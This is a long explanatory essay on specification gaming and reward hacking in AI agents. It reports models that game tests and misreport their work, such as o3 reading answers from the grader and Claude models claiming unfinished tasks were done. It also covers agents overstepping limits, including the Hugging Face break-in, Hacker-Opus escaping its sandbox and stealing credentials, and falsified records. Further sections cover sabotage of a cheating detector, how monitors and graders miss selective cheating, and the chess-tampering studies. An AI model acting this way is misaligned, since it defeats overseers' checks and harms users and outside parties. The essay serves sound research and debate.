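Pan and colleagues built nine deliberately imperfect proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different abilities on the same proxies. They mostly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control and better information.

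For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and did worse on the true objective. In four of those five, the change was sudden. Agents below a certain size behaved acceptably, and larger ones switched to a different strategy.

The clearest case involves cars joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy measures average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger agents parked their cars on the slip road. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten slow to 50 kilometres an hour, so the average is 50. If it stays on the slip road, the other nine drive at 60 and the average rises to (9 × 60 + 0) ÷ 10 = 54, but the waiting car never completes its journey.

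A designer who tested this proxy on a small agent would have found nothing to patch. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than any clip that gaps between objectives and intentions can get worse as systems become more capable. It also undermines the common check of whether the proxy correlates with the true reward. In most of the cases, the two were positively correlated even in agents that were exploiting the difference between them.

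The results for the other four proxies are just as important. For instance, an agent rewarded for surviving in Riverraid without shooting also earned more game points as it grew more capable, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Imperfect proxies are often good enough, even for stronger agents. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the diabetes task, larger agents lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the researchers defined the true aim as low cost.

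Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often each detector would rate a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 50 percent. The best result was 89 percent, but every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. They warned that an agent trained to avoid such a detector might learn to exploit its weaknesses too.

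### Do customers force companies to fix it?

Companies have commercial reasons to remove loopholes. Few people will pay for a delivery robot that drives in circles or a chatbot that gives useless answers, so firms that sell them should lose business to competitors whose products work. On this view, an agent like the boat would be ineffective long before it was dangerous.

The argument fits a wider case for treating AI like earlier technologies. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents their view that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes its claims that safety worries will slow the adoption of AI, perhaps by decades, and that control is enough to limit the risk without alignment.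 The commercial argument depends on both claims, because buyers have to be cautious enough to reject a faulty system, and somebody has to be able to see that it is faulty and switch it off.

Users complained about the flattering GPT-4o update and OpenAI withdrew it within days, which shows that this pressure can work. But OpenAI had also trained the update on users' approval. People often like flattery in a single answer even if they dislike it as a habit, so it can attract customers as well as drive them away. Pan and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which put too much weight on watch time and made its users less satisfied. A company that sells advertising can profit from watch time for years before users' dissatisfaction reduces its income.

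Commercial pressure also works only on failures that somebody can see. Suppose that a system has 100 ways of cheating, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are hard to detect, and that its developers remove 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the hidden ones. Nine of each remain. Cheating has fallen by 82 percent, which is a real improvement, but the hidden share has risen from a tenth to a half. Customers, who mostly see the obvious kind, would think the problem was nearly solved. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

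The robot hand is a small example of how this can happen. Judges who could not see depth would reject a hand that visibly missed the object and approve one that blocked their view. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will go further and put effort into making their work harder to evaluate. They say they have not proved this, and it would need evidence from real systems.

Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a system in a safe, controlled setting, and checking the trained system before deploying it. This would catch many loopholes that no designer foresaw, but it depends on the system staying contained during training and testing. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the harm came before release.

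## Coding agents that cheat on their tests

A programmer can test whether a function works by running it on a few inputs and having a computer compare the results with the right answers. Such tests are a much closer proxy for the real aim than the boat's points were for racing, but they are still a proxy. Coding agents (language models with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs) have found many ways to pass them without doing the work.

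### How code earns reward

A language model learns most of what it knows about programming by learning to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning. They give it a task and a grader, usually a set of tests, let it make several attempts, and reward the ones that pass. Nobody has to read the code, so the method works for very large numbers of tasks.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the grader has two tests. The median of 3, 1, 2 should be 2, and the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 should be 2.5. This function passes both:

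```
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if numbers == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
```

The function contains only the two expected answers, so it has no answer for any other list. This is called special-casing, and it earns the same reward as a correct function.

Special-casing the tests raises the score only on tasks that the model can't yet solve, because honest attempts also pass the easy ones. Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average of its group. If seven of eight attempts at a hard task are honest and score 0, while one special-cases the tests and scores 1, the average is 0.125. Training then makes the cheating approach more likely, because it scored 0.875 above the average, and the honest approaches less likely, because they scored 0.125 below it. If all eight attempts had been honest, all would have scored 0, and the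 model would have learned nothing from the task.

A developer can defeat the median trick by keeping some of the tests hidden. Hidden tests don't help if the agent can alter the scoring, for instance by editing the test file or ending the program early with a signal for success. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, the easiest of which accept any solution containing a particular comment. After practising some of these exploits, models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used unfamiliar ones more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when asked.

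Models can also learn to cheat by imitation. Developers often train a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and *Countdown-Code* reports that a model learned to cheat when as little as 1 percent of those examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent was supposed to make repairs, but its reward depended on what its reports claimed. Over training, its reported score approached the maximum while it did less actual repair.

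### A shortcut the model can describe

The boat's agent had no concept of a race, so it could not have recognized that it was doing the wrong thing. A language model trained on a vast amount of writing about software, however, can usually explain why a median function should work on every list.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, drew attention to this difference in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). One of its tasks asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 wrote code that searched the running grader for the correct answer, already computed there, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing, so METR could not measure its speed properly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

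o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of its attempts at a larger and more varied set. METR thought that the first figure was so much higher probably because agents could see the whole scoring function in those tasks.

The ten answers show that o3 could say what the user wanted, so it doesn't have the boat's excuse of not understanding the aim. Explaining the aim more clearly to such a model may not change what it does. The answers are weaker evidence about what went on while o3 was working, because a model may be able to judge a shortcut correctly when asked about it without that judgment having played any part in the choice. The Redwood Research post on misaligned AIs, published in April 2026, describes the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which often stopped early on large tasks and claimed to have finished.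 When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. The post takes this as a sign that the model might "know at some level", but leaves open whether the knowledge was available to it during the task.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which gives a partial view of how they decide to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the episodes in which a model cheated. The rationale often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare some data, train a small prediction model and measure its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission and saw that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures, and described this as "prioritizing producing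 a valid submission given time constraints".

A person who wrote that would probably be lying, but it is hard to be sure that a language model is, partly because its written reasoning can leave out what matters. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) saw models reason towards an honest solution and then submit a hack that the reasoning never mentioned.

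### How often models cheat

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task and the shortcuts available. Thaman gave 13 models realistic jobs, such as searching a log file, that they could do honestly or by taking a shortcut. Cheating ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When Thaman closed off the easy shortcuts, for instance by removing files that contained answers, cheating fell by 88 percent (5.7 percentage points) and the models completed as many tasks as before, which is good evidence for patching shortcuts. However, some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

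*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, including some outside programming. In a sales job, the model could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In a customer service job, it could withhold the rating link from angry customers. Every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most, and two Claude models did so least. Allowing a model to give up, or telling it not to use a particular exploit, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

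Both papers link the behaviour to reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which developers had made the second model by training the first further in reasoning. The second model gamed its specification more in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere, which is consistent with the large share of coding problems in such training. In Thaman's test, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of runs, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built on the same base with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the DeepSeek models differ in other parts of their training and some of the weaker models in the pairs could not get far enough into a task to cheat on it.

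Most of those models are now old. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) tested 44 model versions, the latest from October 2026, on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, and the fifth contradicted the written instructions, so code that followed the instructions could not pass all five. In one task, the model had to write a function that recognises palindromes, but the fifth test required the answer "no" for "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

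The models cheated in 64 percent of 2,640 attempts, almost always by changing their code to satisfy the bad test rather than by editing the test file. In 99 percent of the cheating attempts, the code also passed the four correct tests, so inability doesn't explain the cheating. The cheating rate depended far more on the version of the model than on pressure. It was 65 percent with no pressure and 61 percent when the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that failed.

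| Family | A version from June to August 2026 | Latest version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5: 80% | Haiku 5.5: 0% |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol: 97% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0% |
| Gemini | 3.6 Flash: 100% | 4 Argon: 13% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus: 68% | 3.8 Max: 17% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813: 60% | V4.1 Flash: 43% |
| Kimi | K3: 95% | K3.1 Pro: 90% |

These large falls are evidence against the view that cheating must rise with capability. The best new versions also told the user about the faulty test in most of their reports, as a good programmer would. Ozer and colleagues couldn't see what the developers had changed, and they warn that newer models may recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. A model that cheats 5 percent of the time would also still have about a 5 percent chance of scoring zero, if the 60 attempts were independent.

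Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both Thaman's study and this one. It cheated in none of Thaman's runs, where an honest solution existed, and in 77 percent of these, where none did. Quoting either figure as "the rate at which Claude cheats" is misleading. A sceptic could add that the instructions in the second test conflicted, because agents were also told that only a solution passing every test would count. An agent that special-cases the bad test and tells the user so has behaved tolerably well. Ozer and colleagues' best estimate is that about half of the cheating agents did mention the problem.

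Laboratory rates are a poor guide to what ordinary users encounter. The website *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents from places such as GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Of its 3,607 reports, only 217 (6.0 percent) are labeled "reward hacking", and 45 are labeled "test tampering". The most common label is "overeagerness", at 43.4 percent. Despite its title, the site rates the harm as negligible in 40.7 percent of reports and minor in another 38.1 percent, but it rates 121 reports (3.4 percent) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

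Like the catalogues of clips, these percentages don't measure how often misbehaviour occurs, because users who had no trouble or never noticed the cheating don't file reports. A language model assigned the labels, and the site describes the entries as reports rather than verified events. The collection is useful as evidence that such misbehaviour affects paying users outside the laboratory, which the older clips could not show.

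### Does cheating spread?

Special-casing a test is a nuisance, but it would be much more worrying if learning to do it changed how a model behaved elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the cheats worked on them.

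The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests for misbehaviour unrelated to passing coding tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its true aims. When they had it work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12 percent of runs by weakening a tool meant to detect cheating. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals.

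*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three measures that worked against the spread in that study: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated nearly all the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Forbidding the cheating increased the wider misbehaviour, as The Decoder reported in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that this is because text written by people associates cheating with bad character, so a model that cheats without permission learns to act like someone who breaks rules in general.

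The set-up was artificial in important ways. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and picked tasks on which the hacks would work, and Anthropic never released the model. Outsiders couldn't repeat the study exactly because it used Anthropic's private model and training tasks.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with four openly available models. Cheating was easy to produce, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the most misaligned models misbehaved in 12.8 percent of cases on average, mostly because it framed a colleague 65 percent of the time in one test. Its rate on every other test was 5.5 percent or lower. Reading the invented documents raised misbehaviour in two of the models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating may not have caused all of the change. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* also reports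 a training run in which cheating did not lead to egregious misalignment. These results suggest that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour but does not reliably do so.

Anthropic later ran a larger version without supplying the hacks in this way. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. They think the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, plausibly shows what a normal training run might produce if a company made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated hacking tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never did so.

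The pattern differed from that of 2025. Qi and colleagues found no sabotage of research and no attempts at self-preservation. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving. One of the team concluded that its misalignment would have been very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. These were simulations of a deliberately neglected model, but one of them reproduced a real incident.

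### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had loosened the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

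METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a system OpenAI used to distribute software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents on this message board had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. ExploitGym's creators had not intended this. Much like a model facing the palindrome test, these agents had no honest way to pass. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent.

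METR found that the agents hardly needed to steal the answers, which early reports had given as the reason for the break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they assumed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent most of their effort getting round that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. They also researched ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the records it examined.

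As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

The known damage was modest compared with the scale of the attack. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reported Hugging Face's statement that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no sign of changes to its public models or software, but was still checking whether the intruder had accessed customer or partner data. OpenAI did not notice the attack as it happened. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected its data, and found evidence three days later that its own agents were responsible.

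METR's account has limits too. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They covered little more than the week of the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say nothing important to their conclusions was removed without readers being told.

### Rogue agents or careless testing?

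Newspapers wrote of agents going rogue, and several experts objected. The computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, arguing that systems built for ExploitGym are meant to get past network restrictions and break into servers, so the attack revealed no surprising new ability and no malice. Language models often produce odd plans, and a company that lets software carry out those plans unsupervised has to restrict what the software can reach. Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness", citing a *Financial Times* report that people had warned the company of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

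Others also criticized the containment. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test did not seem well enclosed or well monitored, and the security researcher Joshua Saxe thought OpenAI should have physically disconnected it from outside networks. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the agent had done what it was asked to do.

A more suspicious reading is that the whole affair was publicity. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* pointed out that AI companies gain from appearing extremely capable and serious about risk, and advised readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel suggested that talk of "going rogue" might serve to blur people's ideas of what AI can do.

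OpenAI probably did not stage the incident for publicity. Alderson noted at the time, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, that Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. METR's investigators later read over a thousand of the agents' records, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

The containment argument is much stronger, and it is correct but incomplete. Better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, and better monitoring would have caught them sooner. But weak containment explains how the agents got out, not why they tried. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. METR found agents that joined the attack after recognising in their own reasoning that it was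 outside their assignment. The Hacker-Opus experiment is also relevant, because the version of the model that wasn't trained to cheat had the same opportunities and didn't take them.

Newport also wrote before METR published, and pictured a single system following one quirky plan. The coordination among hundreds of agents surprised even a member of the investigating team, who called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Newport's point about malice still holds, because nothing in METR's findings suggests the agents were pursuing anything beyond a passing score.

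### Cheating that nobody notices

After the incident, OpenAI wrote that it had patched "a vast majority of reward hacks that OpenAI has observed" (quoted by Forlini). That excludes any hacks OpenAI hadn't observed, which it couldn't have patched.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training favours cheating that goes undetected. Suppose there are 100 training tasks. An honest model solves 60 of them and earns a point for each. A model can pass the other 40 only by cheating. The grader detects the cheating on 30 of those and deducts a point for each, but misses it on the other 10 and awards a point for each.

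- A model that never cheats scores 60.
- A model that cheats on all 40 scores 60 + 10 − 30 = 40.
- A model that cheats only where the grader won't notice scores 60 + 10 = 70.

Training therefore removes models that cheat blatantly and rewards models that cheat selectively more than honest ones. Repeated rounds strengthen this effect, since each round penalises the violations that somebody noticed and keeps rewarding the rest. The paper adds that an agent has more opportunity to cheat selectively than a chatbot. An agent chooses its tools and channels, and whether to put its reasoning into words, so it can affect what a grader sees.

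One reply is that simple habits are easier to learn than selective ones, so a model might become honest in general. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* answers that a preference for simplicity only decides between policies that get about the same reward, and here the honest policy gets less. The argument is sound on its assumptions, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If graders miss very little, or if the model can't tell what they miss, the advantage of selective cheating could be too small to matter. The argument also means that the zeros in the table above could reflect either real honesty or a better sense of when somebody is checking, and that test can't distinguish between the two.

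In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment of this severity. Its tests now include a hacking task that has no permitted solution.

A model can cheat selectively without having a secret plan. The Redwood Research post attributes the behavior its author saw in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to make work look successful, driven by a mix of learned habits rather than one coherent hidden goal. The author often saw the models oversell their work and leave gaps unmentioned, but saw no clear, deliberate lies. Much of this happened on very hard tasks that ran for a long time without supervision, and the author accepts that most people don't use these models that way.

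The author gave about a 70 percent chance that this particular behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. The declines that Ozer and colleagues have since measured fit that forecast, at least for small tasks that a program can check. The author expected similar problems to persist in work that even experts find hard to judge. Asking a second copy of the model to review the first one's work helped only partly, because the reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when its instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for.

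## The chess demonstration and the dispute over its instructions

In February 2025 Palisade Research published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, a study in which language models tampered with a chess game instead of playing it. Almost everyone knows that a chess player isn't allowed to rearrange the pieces, whereas people who don't write software may see nothing wrong with a function that special-cases its tests. News outlets quickly covered the study. Critics later argued that the models had broken no rule they had been given, and that the study showed more about its instructions than about AI.

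### What Palisade tested

Palisade asked seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a free program (or "engine") that plays far better than any person, so none of them had a realistic chance of winning by ordinary play. *Sore loser*, a report for Fortune (Morris, 2025), noted that the models entered their moves through a command line. This also let them run other commands on the computer. Each model had a scratchpad, a text box for its reasoning that the researchers could read.

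TIME reported that the researchers ran hundreds of games with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games and succeeded in 6 percent, while DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. Of the other five models, three tried only when the researchers gave them hints, and OpenAI's newer reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, did not tamper at all. TIME could not establish whether OpenAI had blocked this particular trick or reduced such behaviour more generally.

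With the hints, two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time. According to Klein's Chess.com article, *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". Klein called this "entrapment".

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, told TIME to treat the figures as approximate because developers change their models without notice. The researchers had left out early tests in which o1-preview cheated more often, since its rate later fell. They also thought they had underestimated R1's success rate, because heavy public demand had made the model's service unreliable.

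Palisade later repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and found a larger effect. Summerfield and colleagues, who criticised much of the research on AI scheming, accepted that o3 often cheats, reporting that it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, compared with 8 percent for R1. But they objected that Palisade's definition of a "hack" also covered moves that were merely unexpected, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse the engine. Weak players often make unexpected moves, so such a move is not evidence of cheating.

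### From the paper to the headlines

TIME published the story first, in an exclusive timed for the study's release on 19 February. Security expert Bruce Schneier shared TIME's account under the heading *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*. Fortune called AI a "sore loser" in its headline, and Popular Science said in *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* that AI could already develop deceptive strategies "without any human input". The models did come up with tampering without a hint, but people had given them the goal, the unbeatable opponent and access to the computer.

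Other retellings changed which models cheated. Morris wrote that "many" of the AIs had done so, though only two of the seven had cheated without hints. TechRadar's headline named "ChatGPT o1", though its article correctly named o1-preview, the earlier version. Palisade made the same mistake in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, writing that it had pitted "o1" against Stockfish. Omitting "preview" reverses one of the study's most reassuring results, which was that o1, the more powerful model, did not tamper with the game.

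The OECD's *AI Cheating Behavior in Chess Experiments* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also attributes "disabling oversight" and "lying" to the models in the chess experiments. TIME's article reported both as results of a separate experiment. The software that wrote the entry probably conflated the two.

Scientists repeated the story too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, mentioned it on a podcast, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, did so in a conference talk, a CNN interview and a TIME essay. In the essay, *How to Make AI Safe*, Bengio (2025) wrote that AI models about to lose at chess "hack the computer in order to win". This wording makes an occasional behaviour of some models sound like a general rule, although Bengio added that such examples came from controlled experiments and had done no major harm.

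The link to politicians is less direct. Palisade says that members of Congress have cited its research repeatedly, but the only one its appeal quotes, Representative Scott Perry, was discussing the shutdown experiment. He told a House hearing that an AI had "chosen on occasion" to put its own goals first. The qualifier "on occasion" made his statement more careful than most of the chess headlines.

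Palisade's own conclusion was also more cautious than the headlines. Palisade said the study added to the case that leading AI models "may not currently be on track to alignment or safety". In a Q&A, it wrote that the world was "not there yet" on the machine takeover shown in the *Terminator* films. The paper's title referred to specification gaming, a term that doesn't imply bad character, but its abstract also mentioned hacking.

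### The critics' case

Hacking a chess game ordinarily suggests breaking into a system its owners meant to keep closed, defeating its protections and gaining an unfair advantage. The main critic in the LessWrong discussion of December 2025 found none of this in Palisade's set-up. The models had permission to use the computer, the standard prompt encouraged them to look around before playing, and nothing protected the game's files. Palisade had asked the models to win, without telling them that they were in a tournament or that it wanted to measure their skill at chess.

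The critic added that changing a game file is often innocent. A programmer might do it to check that Stockfish resigns when it should, and a player might do it to practise finishing off a winning position. Few people would call a prisoner a cheat for changing the file after being told that the only way out of a locked room was to defeat a powerful chess engine.

The choice of opponent made the problem worse, since a model that could not beat Stockfish at chess could win only by other means. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on how models explain unexpected faults, describes the chess study as a test of what models do "when honesty and goal achievement come apart". Such a test can be informative, but it doesn't show how often models would cheat when they could succeed honestly.

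David Joerg of Chess.com offered a simpler explanation, telling Klein that AI "isn't malicious" but "extremely literal". Someone who asks an AI to get from one place to another without banning jetpacks should not be surprised if it builds one. The scratchpad only partly supports this explanation. In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then tampered with the game. It read the request literally, but it also distinguished winning from winning fairly.

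### The gazebo and the twigs

The critic explained the objection by comparing two landscaping jobs. In both, a homeowner waves an arm at some scattered branches and asks the landscapers to clear up the mess. On the first job, the landscapers demolish a spotless white gazebo that stands among the branches. On the second, they clear away an unlabelled sculpture that the owner made by sticking twigs into the ground.

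Anyone who demolishes a gazebo on such an instruction either lacks ordinary knowledge or doesn't care what the customer wants, and future customers should hear about it. Clearing away the twigs shows only that the customer gave poor instructions. The critic thought the chess prompt was much closer to the twigs case, and that the results therefore gave little reason to expect bad behaviour elsewhere.

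Palisade had drawn a conclusion about the models themselves. In its list of questions, it addressed why cheating by AI should matter when most people would also cheat to win. It answered, in a line Klein quotes, "We would like AIs to be trustworthy". That answer is relevant only if the tampering revealed a fault in the models and not just in the prompt.

### What the defenders replied

One defender objected that nobody had ever held specification gaming to this standard. People say that the boat in the lagoon gamed its score, but nobody thinks it was malicious, and its instructions were worse than Palisade's. Specification gaming is entirely about gaps between what people ask for and what they want. The critic replied that bad enough instructions can produce many failures from which people learn little about the system itself.

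The defender is right that the study fits the definition of specification gaming. But the boat comparison doesn't justify calling a model a cheat or a sore loser, since people use those words to blame a player. The two cases also differ because a language model, unlike the boat's agent, can often work out what a vague request means. People reasonably expect more of the model, and they learn something about it when it fails.

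Another defender pointed out that people do write such prompts. They give an agent access to their computer, tell it not to stop until it has succeeded, and don't list what it must leave alone. This is the best argument for running the experiment, because a user can lose valuable files to a misunderstanding even if the vagueness of the prompt excuses the model.

A Palisade researcher defended the stronger claim that the behaviour reflected something about the models. All of them received the same instructions and knew the rules of chess, yet most did not tamper with the game. When Palisade asked various models how they would beat a chess engine, they suggested similar tricks, so a lack of imagination doesn't obviously explain the difference. The researcher suspected that some models cared less than others about breaking the rules. The critic answered that the rules of chess are just as clear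 when the board is part of a puzzle, so a model can know them without knowing whether it is playing a game or solving a puzzle.

The differences between models are good evidence that the prompt alone did not determine the result, but they can't show whether the models that tampered misread the request or understood it and disregarded it. Palisade also tried prompts that didn't encourage the models to look around or didn't describe Stockfish as powerful, and o3 still cheated. That weakens the objection that Palisade steered the models towards tampering, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody had explained the purpose of the game.

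The defender who brought up the boat concluded from the study only that careless instructions can easily cause specification gaming, and that preventing it takes little effort in most low-stakes tasks. The defender also thought some press coverage had exaggerated the results. The Palisade researcher proposed further experiments with clearer rules, and others did something similar in 2026.

### The 2026 replications

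In September 2026 Dean Valentine published a new chess test from Goodhart Labs. The prompt included the phrase "being evaluated on your ability to play chess", which gave the game the purpose that Palisade's had lacked. But according to the next sentence, the evaluators wanted to measure the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model could do on its own. A chess engine was available on the same computer, and Valentine counted a game as cheating if the model used that engine to search for a move.

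*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Center for AI Safety study, repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It then replaced the sentence about algorithms with one about measuring "your chess ability with other players". *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, November 2026) kept that sentence but changed how the prompt described the ability under test.

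| Test | Model | Wording | Games in which the model used the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Astra | Original | 18 of 20 |
| Phan and colleagues | Astra | "with other players" | 3 of 20 |
| Phan and colleagues | Fable 5.1 | Original | 6 of 20 |
| Phan and colleagues | Fable 5.1 | "with other players" | 0 of 20 |
| Hoang | Astra | Original | 20 of 20 |
| Hoang | Astra | "your own ability", with a long definition | 0 of 5 |
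| Hoang | Astra | "your own reasoning", no definition | 1 of 10 |
| Hoang | Astra | Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

With the original prompt, Astra won 19 of Hoang's 20 games, drew the other and never disclosed in its final answer that it had used an engine. Hoang's long definition defined "your own ability" as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. It did not mention engines or forbid any tool. In the five games with this definition, Astra read it at the start, did not use the engine and lost every time.

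Five games are enough to show that the definition mattered, but far too few to show that it always works. Across both versions, 5 of the 25 games involved no engine. If the wording had made no difference, the chance that those five would be exactly the five with the definition would be 1 in 53,130. But a model that used the engine in 45 percent of games would still play five in a row without it about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

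Hoang's follow-up provides better support. After trying 41 wordings in three games each, Hoang tested the five most promising in ten new games each, which guards against choosing a wording that did well by chance. Three short definitions built on the word "reasoning" produced no engine use in a combined 30 games. Hoang tested only Astra, because there was no money to test Claude.

Hoang's change also isolates the question better than the one by Phan and colleagues. A model that expects to face "other players" may stop using an engine simply because the game looks winnable without one. Hoang still asked the model to beat the best algorithms and changed only what counted as the model's own ability.

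Hoang reasonably concluded that the results weaken the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule. They don't prove that it misunderstood the original prompt, however, because a definition can hint that somebody will be checking as well as clarify the request. Astra's silence about the engine is also hard to interpret. A model that thought engines were allowed might see no need to mention using one, even though anyone measuring its chess ability would want to know.

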